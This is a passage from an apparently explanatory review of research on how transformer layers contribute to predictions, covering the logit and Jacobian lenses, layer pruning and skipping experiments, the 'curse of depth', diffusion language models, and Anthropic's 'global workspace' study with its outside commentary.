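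The two groups tested several of the same model families, so their results probably differ because of the text they used. Lad and colleagues averaged over a million tokens of varied text, while Curth and colleagues looked at one position where only a few words would fit. The last layers might raise confidence in some contexts and lower it in others. Describing their role as adjusting the candidates' probabilities would cover both cases, as well as the copying that led GPT-J to answer wrongly.

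### Has the model decided?

The logit lens shows how far one word leads another at a given layer, but later layers can still change that lead. Suppose "Mary" leads by 2 at layer 20. "Mary" will stay ahead if later layers change the lead by between −1 and 3 on prompts of this kind, but could fall behind if they can change it by −5. The lens shows a lead of 2 in both cases, so it can't establish on its own whether the answer is already decided. Researchers also need to know how much the remaining layers can change the lead, including through information their attention heads move from other positions.

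Once a model has processed a prompt, we can find the layer after which its top token stayed the same. Belrose and colleagues call the number of layers up to that point the prompt's prediction depth. Pythia 12B tended to learn examples with greater prediction depth later in training. The correlation was positive on all 11 tasks, but ranged from 0.16 to 0.66. This suggests that harder examples take more layers to settle. But prediction depth doesn't show that the outcome was already fixed at that depth, since the top token might have stayed the same only because nothing in the prompt counted against it.

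Patching tests this more directly. Gupta and colleagues took the vector at the last position of a sentiment prompt and copied it into a multiple-choice prompt at the same layer. When they copied it at an early layer, the model still answered with a letter from A to D. When they copied it past a certain depth, the model answered "positive" or "negative", even though the rest of the prompt asked for a letter. By that depth, the vector at the last position encoded what kind of answer to give, and the later layers didn't replace it.

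In three of the four models, the change came at about the depth where the tuned lens first showed all the permitted options in the top ranks. In Llama3-8B, the lens placed the change too late, partly because "neutral" took up one of the top ranks. The test shows when the model settles on the set of options, but not when it settles on "positive" rather than "negative". The switching between options in the second half of the network suggests that this often happens much later.

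## Does a network need all of its layers?

The most direct way to find out whether a network needs a layer is to remove it. Researchers first did this with image classifiers, and the results depended on what they replaced the layer with and which other layers they left unchanged.

### Image networks

Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019), in *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, trained image classifiers and saved each one's initial random weights. After training, they reset one layer at a time, either to its initial weights or to new random ones, and tested the network without retraining it.

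Zhang and colleagues replaced the weights in individual layers of a small network trained to recognize handwritten digits. New random weights in any layer reduced accuracy to the level of guessing, but resetting a layer to the weights it had before training did serious damage only in the first layer. They call a layer "critical" if this reset destroys the network's performance and "ambient" if it makes little difference. The distance a layer's weights had moved during training didn't reliably predict which kind it was.

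This network still needs its ambient layers, because replacing their weights with different random ones ruins its performance. It can do without the changes that training made to them. The other layers have adapted to the particular random weights the ambient layers started with, and use whatever those weights compute.

Wider networks had more robust upper layers, and harder tasks made more layers sensitive. The critical layers were at the bottom in plain convolutional networks but spread through the whole depth in residual networks.

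A residual network consists of blocks that add their output to their input, as the layers of a transformer do. In *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) deleted single blocks from a trained network with 110 layers in 54 blocks. Accuracy fell noticeably only when the deleted block was one that shrinks the image. Deleting any layer from VGG, a convolutional network whose layers don't add their input to their output, reduced accuracy to the level of random guessing.

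Their explanation starts from the output of two blocks f₁ and f₂ for an input y₀:

y₂ = y₀ + f₁(y₀) + f₂(y₀ + f₁(y₀))

In a residual network with two blocks, information can pass through both blocks, either one, or neither, which makes four paths. With n blocks there are 2ⁿ paths, and deleting one block leaves half of them intact, whereas VGG has only one path. When Veit and colleagues deleted ten of a network's 54 blocks, 2⁴⁴ paths remained and the error was about 20%. More than 95% of the original paths run through 19 to 35 blocks, and most of the gradient in training came from paths only 10 to 34 layers deep. They conclude that the network behaves like a collection of fairly shallow networks. This description is loose because the blocks are nonlinear. A block's response to a sum of inputs isn't the sum of its responses to each input, so the paths aren't separate networks.

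Removing one layer at a time also says little about removing several, because more than one layer may supply the same information. Zhang and colleagues compared resetting single blocks with two ways of doing without a whole group of them. They trained new networks in which all blocks except the first of each stage stayed at their starting weights, and others that lacked these blocks altogether. (A stage is a run of blocks that work at the same image size.) The table gives the error on new images:

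| Network and dataset | Intact | One block reset (average) | Group never trained | Group absent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-152, CIFAR-10 | 8.5% | 8.7% | 9.2% | 9.2% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 34.7% | 38.5% | 44.4% | 41.5% |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 31.7% | 32.4% | 35.8% | 41.5% |

For ResNet-152 on ImageNet, resetting one ambient block lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point on average, but a network without any of the ambient blocks was about ten points less accurate. On the easier CIFAR-10, leaving out all the ambient blocks lowered accuracy by less than one point. Resetting them all together in a trained network lowered accuracy much more than either kind of retraining did. However, the network could tolerate the loss of about half its layers if Zhang and colleagues chose them carefully, for instance every other block.

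### Cutting layers out of language models

Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, removed whole blocks of consecutive layers from language models with 2.7 to 70 billion weights. To choose a block of n layers, they compared the stream entering layer l with the stream entering layer l + n, at the last token of each text:

distance = arccos(cosine of the angle between the two vectors) / π

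The distance is 0 if the vectors point the same way and 0.5 if they are at right angles. The researchers removed the block with the smallest average distance, joined the layers on either side of it, and trained the model a little more, which they call "healing".

On MMLU, a test of general knowledge with four options per question, accuracy stayed nearly level as more layers were removed, then dropped suddenly to the level of random guessing. The drop came after removing 45–55% of the layers in the Llama 2 models, 35% in Mistral 7B, 25% in Phi-2 and about 20% in the first Qwen models. The block of layers that changed its input least was usually deep in the network, but the last layer changed its input a great deal and had to be kept.

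Gromov and colleagues also tried removing the deepest layers except the last one. Without healing, this ruined Llama-2-70B even when they removed few layers. With healing, it worked about as well as choosing the block by distance. Healing used a small amount of ordinary web text, so the model probably didn't relearn the facts that MMLU tests. Much of the original damage must have come from the mismatch between the layers on either side of the gap. A large drop after removing a layer can therefore exaggerate how much the model depends on what that layer computes.

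On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Llama-2-70B lost accuracy as soon as any layers were removed. When Gromov and colleagues had the same model write out its reasoning on MMLU, accuracy again stayed level at first as they removed layers, so the loss on GSM8K may not come from small errors accumulating in its long written answers. They suggest that the deeper layers matter more for reasoning than for stored knowledge.

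Accuracy also fell immediately on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of how an everyday situation continues, which complicates this interpretation. HellaSwag is usually scored by comparing the probabilities a model gives to whole endings, so small errors in those probabilities may matter more there than on MMLU, where only the order of four options counts. The loss on ordinary text also rose steadily with every layer removed, even after healing. The deeper layers were therefore contributing to predictions, but MMLU accuracy was too coarse a measure to show this.

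Further training doesn't easily restore the mathematical ability that models lose when layers are removed. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) reports that pruned models still scored well below the original on GSM8K even after researchers retrained all the remaining weights on GSM8K answers.

### What the second half of the layers does

Csordás and colleagues asked whether deep language models use their later layers to build on earlier results or only to make smaller adjustments. Most of their experiments used Llama 3.1 70B and ten randomly chosen GSM8K problems.

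They started with how much each layer changes the residual stream:

relative contribution = ‖attention output + MLP output‖ / ‖stream on arrival‖

where ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector. The ratio was fairly steady in the first half of the network, dropped sharply around the middle, especially for attention, and rose again in the last few layers. The direction of the updates changed at about the same depth. In much of the first half, a layer's output pointed partly against the stream, which suggests that it was erasing something. In the second half it pointed partly along the stream, strengthening what was already there.

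A small update can still be important, so they also skipped layers:

1. Run the model on a text and record what every layer adds to the stream.
2. Run it again, but let the stream pass layer s unchanged.
3. For each later layer, calculate ‖new output − old output‖ / ‖old output‖.
4. Take the largest value over all tokens and texts, in case a layer matters only rarely.

Skipping a layer in the first half of the network changed what later layers added. Skipping one in the second half changed this much less, but it changed the model's output probabilities about as much as skipping one in the first half. The late layers therefore matter for the prediction but depend little on one another.

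In a second version of the experiment, Csordás and colleagues skipped the layer only for tokens up to a certain point and measured the effect on the tokens after it. Only attention can carry the effect to those later tokens. Skipping a layer in the second half had almost no effect on them, except for a few layers near the top. Some decline is unavoidable because fewer attention heads come after a late layer to use its output, and none come after the last. But that alone would cause a gradual decline rather than a drop in the middle of the network.

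They interpret the first half as gathering information and computing results that other tokens can use, and the second half as refining the probabilities for the next token. The logit lens predictions started to approach the final ones at the same depth, which supports this view. The view also resembles the "guess-then-refine" account of Gupta and colleagues.

Qwen3-32B was an exception. Its early layers made little use of one another's results from earlier tokens, and the model combined information from those tokens only around layer 40. Its later layers contributed more than its early ones, so weaker later layers aren't a general property of transformers.

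A later experiment shows that some of what deep layers compute would be useful earlier. In *Write Back the Δ*, Ye, Hu and colleagues (2026) took the difference between the stream at a deep layer and at an earlier one, and added it back at the earlier layer for another pass. In Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers, the best single route for predicting ordinary text ran from layer 26 to layer 13. When a small trained network chose the routes and the model's own weights stayed fixed, accuracy rose by an average of 4.7 percentage points on questions that combine several facts, and by 2.1 to 2.3 points over all the reasoning tests. Layers well past the middle evidently do more than make final adjustments to the next token's probabilities, but in a normal pass the earlier layers can't use what they compute.

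#### The same steps in a larger model

If extra layers allow new kinds of computation, a deep model's activations should contain things that a shallower model's lack. Csordás and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5 models of 28 and 48 layers. For every pair of layers, one from each model, they trained a linear map to predict the larger model's activations from the smaller model's.

Layers matched best at the same relative depth. For example, layer 14 of 28 corresponded roughly to layer 24 of 48. The paper concludes that the larger model spreads the same computation over more steps. The pattern suggests that the two models do things in a similar order, but a map can match best at the same relative depth and still miss part of the activations, and that part could contain new computation. The result also comes from only one pair of models.

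Csordás and colleagues found that deeper models scored higher on benchmarks across 132 open base models, even after accounting for width. The deeper models could still be using their extra layers inefficiently, because many small improvements can add up.

### Do harder problems use more layers?

The number of layers limits how many dependent steps a transformer can take in one pass, so one might expect problems with more steps to use more layers. Csordás and colleagues tested this by replacing the residual stream with its mean (mean ablation), at one token and one layer at a time. If the replacement stops affecting the answer after some layer, the model has already taken the information it uses from that token.

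When Llama 3.1 worked out a sum with several steps, all the numbers stopped mattering around the middle of the network. One would expect the numbers for the later steps to matter for longer, since the model can use them only after finishing the earlier steps. The results were less clear for questions that combine two facts, though ablation in the second half of the network again had little effect.

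For a more systematic test, they calculated a depth score:

d = Σ l · e(l) / Σ e(l)

where e(l) is the effect of skipping layer l on later tokens. In a four-layer model with effects of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the score is 2. If a harder problem reversed the effects, it would rise to 3. They compared scores for questions that combine different numbers of facts and for competition problems of different difficulty, with 20 examples at each level. The score didn't rise in either case. With so few examples, a small increase could have escaped them.

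Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, extended the question to Qwen2.5 models of four sizes. Effective depth is meant to be the number of layers that do computation on which later steps build. They estimated it in three ways: where updates switch from erasing the stream to strengthening it, where the difference between the logit lens's prediction and the final one falls below half its maximum, and where the two predictions first share more than 30% of their top five tokens. On GSM8K, this gave:

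| Model | Layers | Updates start strengthening | Difference halves | Top tokens overlap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28 | 61% of depth | 82% | 86% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 28 | 43% | 86% | 89% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | 65% | 85% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 64 | 73% | 91% | 94% |

Hu, Zhou and Zhang conclude that larger models use about the same share of their layers. They also found that this share didn't increase in versions of the models trained to write out long reasoning, or on harder benchmarks. Their measures are too crude to show much more than the absence of a large effect. For one 1.5-billion-weight model, the lens difference put the effective depth at layer 1 on GSM8K but at layers 20 and 24 on two other benchmarks, and they acknowledge that their lens measures are unstable. Estimates for Qwen2.5-32B range from 73% to 94% depending on the measure, so a figure for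 "effective depth" means little unless the measure is given. *Leveraging the true depth of LLMs* (2025) defines depth differently, by how far layers can be shuffled, merged, removed or run in parallel before the predictions get much worse.

#### Family stories

Curth and colleagues thought such studies might have missed an effect because they averaged over many answer tokens and defined difficulty loosely. Their task uses short stories about family relationships. For example, a story says that Michael has a son, John, and that John has a sister, Elizabeth, and the model has to complete a sentence about how Elizabeth is related to Michael. This takes two steps, or hops, and the longest stories in the main test took ten. Every answer is a single token, such as "daughter", so the model has to work it out without writing down intermediate results. Curth and colleagues tested 100 stories of each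 length on models with up to 14 billion weights.

In most of the smaller models, correct answers first appeared in the logit lens at the same layer regardless of chain length. In several larger models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4-Reasoning, correct answers appeared several layers earlier for short chains than for long ones. Patching maps of these larger models also showed that mixing between tokens began earlier for longer chains.

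The effect in these pretrained models is limited. Many of them solved few of the long stories, and the layers a model uses when it fails don't show how many it would need to succeed. Information also reached the final token earlier in the longer stories, but this pattern disappeared when Curth and colleagues used a wider range of relationships.

Training GPT-2 and Pythia models on 1,000 stories made the evidence clearer. Some models had all their weights trained, while others were trained with LoRA, which here made only small adjustments to the attention parts. With both methods, the models used more layers to move information between tokens when the chains were longer. The correct answer also appeared at later layers for longer chains, but only in the models that had all their weights trained.

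However, the fully trained models lost their general ability to model language and did worse on stories of 11 to 15 hops, longer than any in training. The LoRA models kept their language ability and handled the longer stories. Curth and colleagues suggest that the fully trained models already used all their depth on the story lengths in their training data, leaving none for longer stories.

Csordás and colleagues found something similar in small transformers trained from scratch on arithmetic, although they examined only four examples. Those models used more depth for later steps, but further training of Llama 3.2 3B made little difference. Transformers can therefore learn to use more layers for harder problems, but they seem to learn this only slightly from ordinary training on text.

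#### Choosing layers for each problem

A model might also be able to solve a problem with fewer layers than it normally runs. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Skip a Layer or Loop It?*, searched for ways to skip or repeat layers that would give the right answer to a mathematics problem. They found shorter sequences of layers that still worked for 71.9% of the problems the models already solved, and shorter sequences that corrected 34.0% of the wrong answers. Harder problems more often required skipped or repeated layers.

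The search had access to the right answer and tried many sequences for each problem, so some of them may have succeeded by luck. Li and colleagues also trained a small network to choose the sequence without being given the answer, and this still improved accuracy, so luck can't explain all of the improvement. The result shows that a full pass is often longer than necessary, but not which layers it relies on, because skipping one layer changes the input to all the layers after it.

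### The curse of depth

The transformer's design is one proposed reason for weak later layers. Most current models use pre-layer normalisation. Each part of a layer rescales its input but adds its output to the original stream, which is not rescaled until the end. This makes deep models much easier to train, but *DepthBench* (2026) notes that it doesn't guarantee they make full use of their later layers.

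*Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) gives a simple calculation. Suppose each layer adds a vector of length 1 in an independent random direction. In a space with many dimensions, these vectors are nearly at right angles, so their squared lengths add up. After L layers, the squared length of the stream is about L, and its length is about √L. The next layer's relative contribution is therefore

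1 / √L

which is 50% after 4 layers, 20% after 25 and about 11% after 80. To overwrite what is in the stream, a layer would need an output about as long as the stream itself. Models can learn to produce longer outputs in later layers, and to some extent they do, but most training procedures penalise large weights.

The growth also makes later layers less sensitive to one another. Rescaling a long stream shrinks everything in it, including what the previous layer just added. A late layer therefore receives almost the same input whether or not the previous layer ran, which may be part of why Csordás and colleagues found so little dependence between late layers. *Mix-LN* (2024) explains that the derivative of each late layer approaches that of a layer that passes its input on unchanged, so these layers contribute little to learning. Sun and colleagues named this the "curse of depth".

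*When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) restates the mathematical argument for the curse, which assumes random, independent weights and activations whose variance grows exponentially with depth. Trained models need not meet these assumptions. The paper also reports controlled experiments in which deeper models made poorer use of their layers. Still, growth of the residual stream can't be the whole explanation. The argument predicts that layers' contributions decline gradually, but in Llama 3.1 70B they dropped suddenly around the middle. Qwen3-32B has the same kind of normalisation as Llama but makes more use of its later layers.

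Attempts to fix the problem have had mixed results. Sun and colleagues proposed multiplying the rescaled input of layer l by 1/√l to limit the growth. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) found that this concentrated computation in earlier layers instead of making later ones more useful. Models that started with few layers and gained more during training did use their later layers more, and nearly always had higher depth scores.

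*LayerRoPE* (2026) trained models with up to 512 layers. With ordinary pre-layer normalisation, the loss stopped improving after 256 layers and was worse at 512. With the 1/√l correction, the loss got worse beyond 96. The paper's own design, which widens the residual stream instead of limiting its growth, kept improving almost up to 512 layers. Kimi K3 has 93 layers, so if these results hold for models of its size, a conventional model that deep could still improve with more layers despite the curse, even if each one contributes less.

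### Diffusion language models

The location of the least necessary layers also seems to depend on how a model learns. A diffusion language model learns to restore a whole passage in which many tokens are missing, and it produces text by filling in the gaps over several passes instead of writing from left to right. *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs* (Goel, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2026) compared three models of similar size: LLaDA, a diffusion model trained from scratch; Qwen2.5, which predicts the next token; and Dream, which started from Qwen2.5's weights and then trained as a diffusion model.

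In LLaDA, the stream hardly changed direction from one layer to the next in layers 1 to 13 of 32, with cosine similarities above 0.95. The larger changes came later, the reverse of the pattern in Llama 3.1. Neither Qwen2.5 nor Dream had such a stretch of early layers. Goel and colleagues then skipped the layers that changed the stream's direction least, never two in a row and without further training. Accuracy on GSM8K was:

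| Layers skipped | LLaDA-8B-Instruct | Dream-7B-base | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 79% | 74% | 62% |
| 2 | 75% | 75% | 51% |
| 4 | 74% | 50% | 26% |
| 6 | 74% | 16% | 4% |

LLaDA kept nearly all its accuracy on mathematics when six layers were skipped, mostly from the first 40–60% of the network. The version of Dream trained to follow instructions fell to 14% when four layers were skipped, so diffusion training on top of Qwen2.5's weights didn't reliably make the model robust to skipping layers. Dream's similarity pattern also stayed close to Qwen2.5's, which suggests that a model's early training has a lasting influence on how it divides work between layers. The cause of LLaDA's early redundancy is uncertain because it was the only diffusion model in the comparison trained from scratch, and it differs from Qwen2.5 in more than its training objective.

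LLaDA's robustness also depended on the rule against skipping neighbouring layers. With eight layers skipped under this rule, it kept 94% of its original accuracy on GSM8K and 60% on HumanEval, a programming test. When Goel and colleagues allowed neighbouring layers to be skipped, these figures fell to 40% and 8%. The early layers could replace one another only while enough of them remained.

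## Do some middle-layer representations serve many tasks at once?

The first half of Llama 3.1 computes results that later layers and later tokens use. Several computations may need the same result. For example, a text about France might go on to mention its capital, language or currency. A network could represent the country separately for each purpose, or use one representation for all of them.

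In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) present evidence for shared representations in the middle layers of Anthropic's Claude models. They found the representations with a new tool, the Jacobian lens, and ran most of their experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### The Jacobian lens

The logit lens leaves out all the layers after the one it reads. The Jacobian lens instead estimates what those layers do on average. Suppose we add a small vector δ to the residual stream at layer l and token position t. The final vector at position t, and at every later position t′, then changes by approximately

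[∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(l, t)] δ

The table in brackets is called the Jacobian. Each entry is the rate at which one number in the final vector changes when one number in the earlier vector increases slightly. Back-propagation can compute these rates.

The Jacobian differs between prompts and between positions, so Gurnee and colleagues average it:

J(l) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(l, t) over many prompts, all t and all t′ ≥ t

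They used 1,000 passages of 128 tokens each. The lens multiplies an activation by this single table and then applies the usual final step:

lens output at layer l = softmax(U · Norm(J(l)h(l)))

If J(l) left every vector unchanged, this would be the logit lens.

The averaging is necessary because the same direction can have different effects in different prompts. Take a direction that represents spiders. The table gives invented numbers for how much a small push along it raises three logits:

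| Prompt | "spider" | "8" | "web" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A question about the number of legs | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0 |
| A story set in a cellar | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 |
| A list of animals | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

From this question alone, we would label this direction "8", but the average gives "spider", the word the direction generally makes the model more likely to say, now or later.

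Some pairs of positions contribute far more to the average than others. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) found that the large Jacobians occur mostly where t = t′ and at a few particular positions. It proposes averaging over only the strongest pairs and treating the rest as noise.

The tuned lens is trained to match the model's final prediction. On a question whose answer was "red", it ranked "red" first from 38% of the model's depth onwards, while the Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". The Jacobian lens was the worst of the three lenses at predicting the next token, but Gurnee and colleagues don't regard this as a fault because they want to see the intermediate steps.

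Anthropic invited three replies to the study and published them together as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). One is by Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind. Nanda explains that a map fitted to the last layer includes whatever the model has worked out by that layer, while the Jacobian measures only what a tiny increase in something already present would make the model output. He adds that most of the measured advantage over the logit lens comes from counting effects on future tokens. For example, "basketball" is an unlikely next word after "Michael Jordan", but it may well come up later in the text.

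### The J-space

The lens gives every token in the vocabulary a direction at each layer. The vocabulary has more tokens than the stream has numbers, so combinations of these directions can produce practically any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the activations that are sums of only a few directions, with positive weights. They usually allow at most 25 directions, a limit they call somewhat arbitrary.

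Suppose the stream has two numbers, and three tokens have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1). If a sum may use only one direction, the J-space consists of three rays from the origin. The activation (3, 0.2) lies on none of them. The nearest point on a ray is (3, 0). This is the activation's J-space component, and the remainder is (0, 0.2). If a sum could use two directions, every activation would lie in the J-space.

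### A band of middle layers

Gurnee and colleagues measured 25 evenly spaced layers and renumbered them from 0 to 100, so their "layer 38" is 38% of the way through the model. Neighbouring measurements are about four percentage points apart.

In one test, the model was told to concentrate on evaluating 3² − 2 while copying an unrelated sentence. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens showed "arithmetic" and "math", then "nine" at later layers, then "seven". In the last few layers it showed "edly", the rest of the word.

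This example is typical of the three regions that they describe:

| Depth | What the lens shows |
| --- | --- |
| Up to about 38% | Mostly noise |
| About 38% to 92% | Concepts related to the text or the task |
| From about 92% | The next token |

Several measurements changed at about the same depths. From about a third of the way through the model, the lens gave a few tokens much higher scores than the rest, and its top token began to persist from one position to the next. In the last few layers, the top token persisted less and usually matched the model's actual prediction. A CKA comparison of the token directions at different layers also divided the model into three blocks. Two other groups, using different measures, found a change at around 85% of depth, somewhat earlier than the last boundary here.

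Gurnee and colleagues say that sampling so few layers makes the boundaries look sharper than they are. A more serious problem is that all these measurements depend on the lens. The early layers might contain similar concepts in a form that the average Jacobian can't pick up.

#### Blended countries

To get around this problem, they looked for a change at the start of the band without using the lens. They took 40 sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" and 16 pairs of countries. In place of a country's embedding, they inserted a mixture of two:

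(1 − α) · embedding of B + α · embedding of A

They raised α from 0 to 1 and recorded the stream at that position in every layer. If h_A and h_B are the activations for the unmixed countries, the position of a mixed activation h on the line between them is

share = (h − h_B) · (h_A − h_B) / ‖h_A − h_B‖²

which is 0 for country B and 1 for country A.

In early layers, the share rose roughly in proportion to α. From about layer 38, it stayed close to 0 until α reached a threshold, then jumped to nearly 1. When the mixture was evenly balanced, the share was around 0.5 in early layers. About halfway through the model, the share for the J-space component was usually close to 0 or 1, depending on the sentence, while the share for the rest of the activation was often still near 0.5. The rest of the activation represented mainly one country only in slightly later layers.

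So the model does change near the start of the band, regardless of what the lens can detect. But the change is spread over many layers. The range of α over which the share rises from 10% to 90% narrowed steeply between layers 21 and 42. Real tokens also don't have blended embeddings, so the result may not tell us where the model settles the meaning of an ordinary ambiguous word such as "bank".

Gurnee and colleagues ran this test because of global workspace theory, which holds that the brain runs many specialised processes separately, and that information becomes available for speech and deliberate reasoning when it enters a workspace they share. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026), two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, describe "ignition", the sudden, all-or-none entry of information into the workspace. Their first draft asked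 for a test with inputs of graded strength. They accept that the later analyses show the J-space moving quickly to one of two readings, but they still regard ignition as not fully demonstrated.

### One representation, several uses

To test whether the model uses these directions, Gurnee and colleagues swapped how far an activation extends along two of them. For example, an activation that extends 3 units along "spider" and 0 along "ant" would then extend 0 along "spider" and 3 along "ant". The part of the activation at right angles to both directions stays the same. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", this swap changed the model's answer from "8" to "6". Neither the prompt nor the answer contains the word "spider".

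A shared representation should work the same way across many questions. Gurnee and colleagues replaced the representation of "France" with that of "China" in a band of middle layers while the model completed sentences about France's capital, language and continent. In each case, the model gave the answer for China.

The full test covered countries, months, animals and numbers, with four questions per category and 12 swaps per question. The expected answer came first in 76 of 192 trials, and doubling the strength of the swap raised this to 101. At normal strength, it came first in 42 of 48 trials for countries, in 34 of 96 for months and animals together, and never for numbers. Swaps tended to fail when the lens showed the original concept only weakly. The evidence that one representation serves many tasks is therefore strong for countries but much weaker for the other categories. The model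 may process small numbers outside the J-space, or represent them along directions that don't match the tokens for those numbers.

On a set of 50 two-step questions, swapping the intermediate concept (such as "France") took effect a median of about 17% earlier than swapping the answer (such as "Paris"). This suggests that the intermediate swap doesn't work merely because the two directions are similar. If swapping countries simply swapped capitals, both swaps should work at the same depth. The intermediate swap succeeded for 70% of the questions in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

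Gurnee and colleagues also compared the J-space with the rest of the activation. They computed a vector for each intermediate concept without the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that implied the concept and subtracting the average for all the concepts. Then they split each vector into its J-space component, which typically held 10–15% of the variance, and the remainder. Over 90 questions, swapping the J-space component changed the answer as expected 61% of the time, compared with 28% for the remainder. When they also held the concept's J-space coordinates at their normal values, the remainder's success rate fell to 6%, so most of its effect had evidently passed through the J-space.

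### Tasks that do without the J-space

The same information can matter for one task through the J-space and for another without it. Gurnee and colleagues showed the model eight passages whose language was obvious but never stated, and swapped that language for another at the tokens of the question. For a Spanish passage and a swap to French, the results were:

| Task | Normal | After the swap |
| --- | --- | --- |
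| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in this language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Does a French sentence interrupt the passage? | Yes | Yes |

"Spanish" appeared in the lens about as often whether or not the swap affected the answer, so its presence didn't show that the model was using it. The swap covered only the question, so the model could still have picked up the language from the passage when continuing that passage.

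A second experiment closes this gap by making the swap at every position. The model continued 11 passages with lines of roughly equal length, which requires keeping track of how many characters are in the line. It broke its lines at about the right place, but the lens showed no numbers, and replacing every number in the forties with one in the sixties didn't move the line break. When Gurnee and colleagues asked the model how long the line was, numbers appeared at 20 positions in one passage, and the swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. When they asked only for the number's first letter, numbers appeared at even more positions, and the swap changed the answer from "F" to "S".

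The J-space can also represent a property that the text doesn't have. When researchers told the model to imagine that some JavaScript code was Python, the lens score for "python" rose greatly, but a probe for Python that read only the rest of the activation barely responded. The probe responded strongly to real Python code. A word in the lens may reflect what the prompt asks the model to consider, while other parts of the activation still represent what the text is.

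#### Removing the most active directions

For a broader test, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active J-space directions at every position in a band of layers. They spared the directions for the model's ten most likely next tokens, so that the test wouldn't simply stop it from saying the next word. With the widest band, the results on 14 tasks were:

| Effect | Tasks |
| --- | --- |
| Little or none | Multiple-choice knowledge questions (MMLU), odd one out, finding an answer in a passage, sentiment, judging whether a sentence is grammatical |
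| Worse than an intact Haiku 4.5 | Two-step questions, analogies, decoding a cipher, trivia, summaries, translation, writing sonnets |
| Depended on written steps | GSM8K mathematics, which suffered much less when the model wrote out its reasoning than when it answered directly |

Accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, but the model could still classify text and recall facts for multiple-choice questions. Writing out the steps probably reduced the need to hold intermediate results in the J-space.

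Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes the result as Claude losing "its higher-order cognitive functions", which is broader than the evidence supports. MMLU and the trivia test both test knowledge, but removing the directions harmed only the trivia results. In all five tasks the model could still do, it selects from given options, assigns a label or copies words from the prompt, whereas the seven tasks it did worse on require it to produce its own words. The J-space may therefore matter for producing new content as well as for reasoning. A fairer comparison would use the same two-step questions with and without answer options.

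A direction's effect also depends on its depth. In another experiment, a sentence mentioned croissants and the Louvre, and the model had to name either the implied country or a different one. Removing the "France" direction in layers 38 to 54 hardly affected the model's ability to name France, but made it about five times as likely to say "France" when the task was to name a different country. Removing the direction in layers 75 to 92 made "France" less likely in both tasks. The model seems to use the concept in the earlier layers to determine what to do, and in the later ones to prepare the word.

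### How much the J-space holds

Gurnee and colleagues estimated how many J-space directions are active at once by reconstructing each activation from more and more of them, until another one helped no more than a random direction would. In the middle band, this typically took about 25 directions. Together they never explained more than a tenth of the variance in the activations, after subtracting what random directions would explain. This small share understates their importance, since the J-space components affected the answers much more than the rest of the activations did.

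Twenty-five directions can represent fewer than 25 separate ideas. When the model read lists of 80 unrelated words, the lens showed only about six of the words at a time across the whole middle band, and one or two in a single layer. When all the words belonged to one category, nearly the entire list appeared after the first few items, including words the model hadn't read yet. The model was probably representing the category through many related tokens. Dehaene and Naccache also think 25 is too high a count of ideas.

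Patrick Butlin and three co-authors reply that a count of J-space directions could instead be too low, because some concepts may have no matching token. They think the study gives strong evidence that some representations are available for reports, reasoning and many later computations. They are less sure that these representations form a single system, with common mechanisms that control what enters it and what it affects. A workspace as the brain theory describes it would also have to connect specialised modules, which nobody has shown in Claude.

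The best evidence for a common mechanism comes from the model's weights. In the middle layers, the next MLP amplified J-space directions up to about ten times as much as random ones. Some attention heads copied J-space directions between positions more strongly and accurately than other directions. Gurnee and colleagues placed a concept in the J-space while the model read a prompt, then asked it to name the concept. Its success rate fell from 54% to 9% when they switched off the 1% of heads in the middle band that best copied J-space directions. Switching off the same number of random heads in the same layers did not lower it. But the lens selects directions by how much they affect the model's output, so Butlin and colleagues note that we would expect these directions to be unusually influential anyway. The heads may also copy only part of the J-space.

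Dehaene and Naccache consider the similarities with the brain important but also list differences. The brain keeps information in its workspace through loops of activity, whereas a transformer's forward pass runs in one direction. The J-space also has no dedicated neurons, because its directions use the same neurons as everything else. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether any of this involves subjective experience.

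### Open models and missing concepts

Nanda and two students repeated parts of the study on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, with a lens fitted on only 25 passages. They obtained similar results in some experiments but not in others:

| Test | Result in Qwen |
| --- | --- |
| Swapping what the model reports | Weak effect in the expected direction |
| Holding a concept in mind while copying text | Moderate success |
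| CKA between layers | Less distinct blocks, with two or three overlapping bands in the middle |
| Finding and swapping concepts across languages | Worked |
| Two-step facts | Swapping the answer worked better than swapping the intermediate concept |
| Planned rhymes and arithmetic | Failed |

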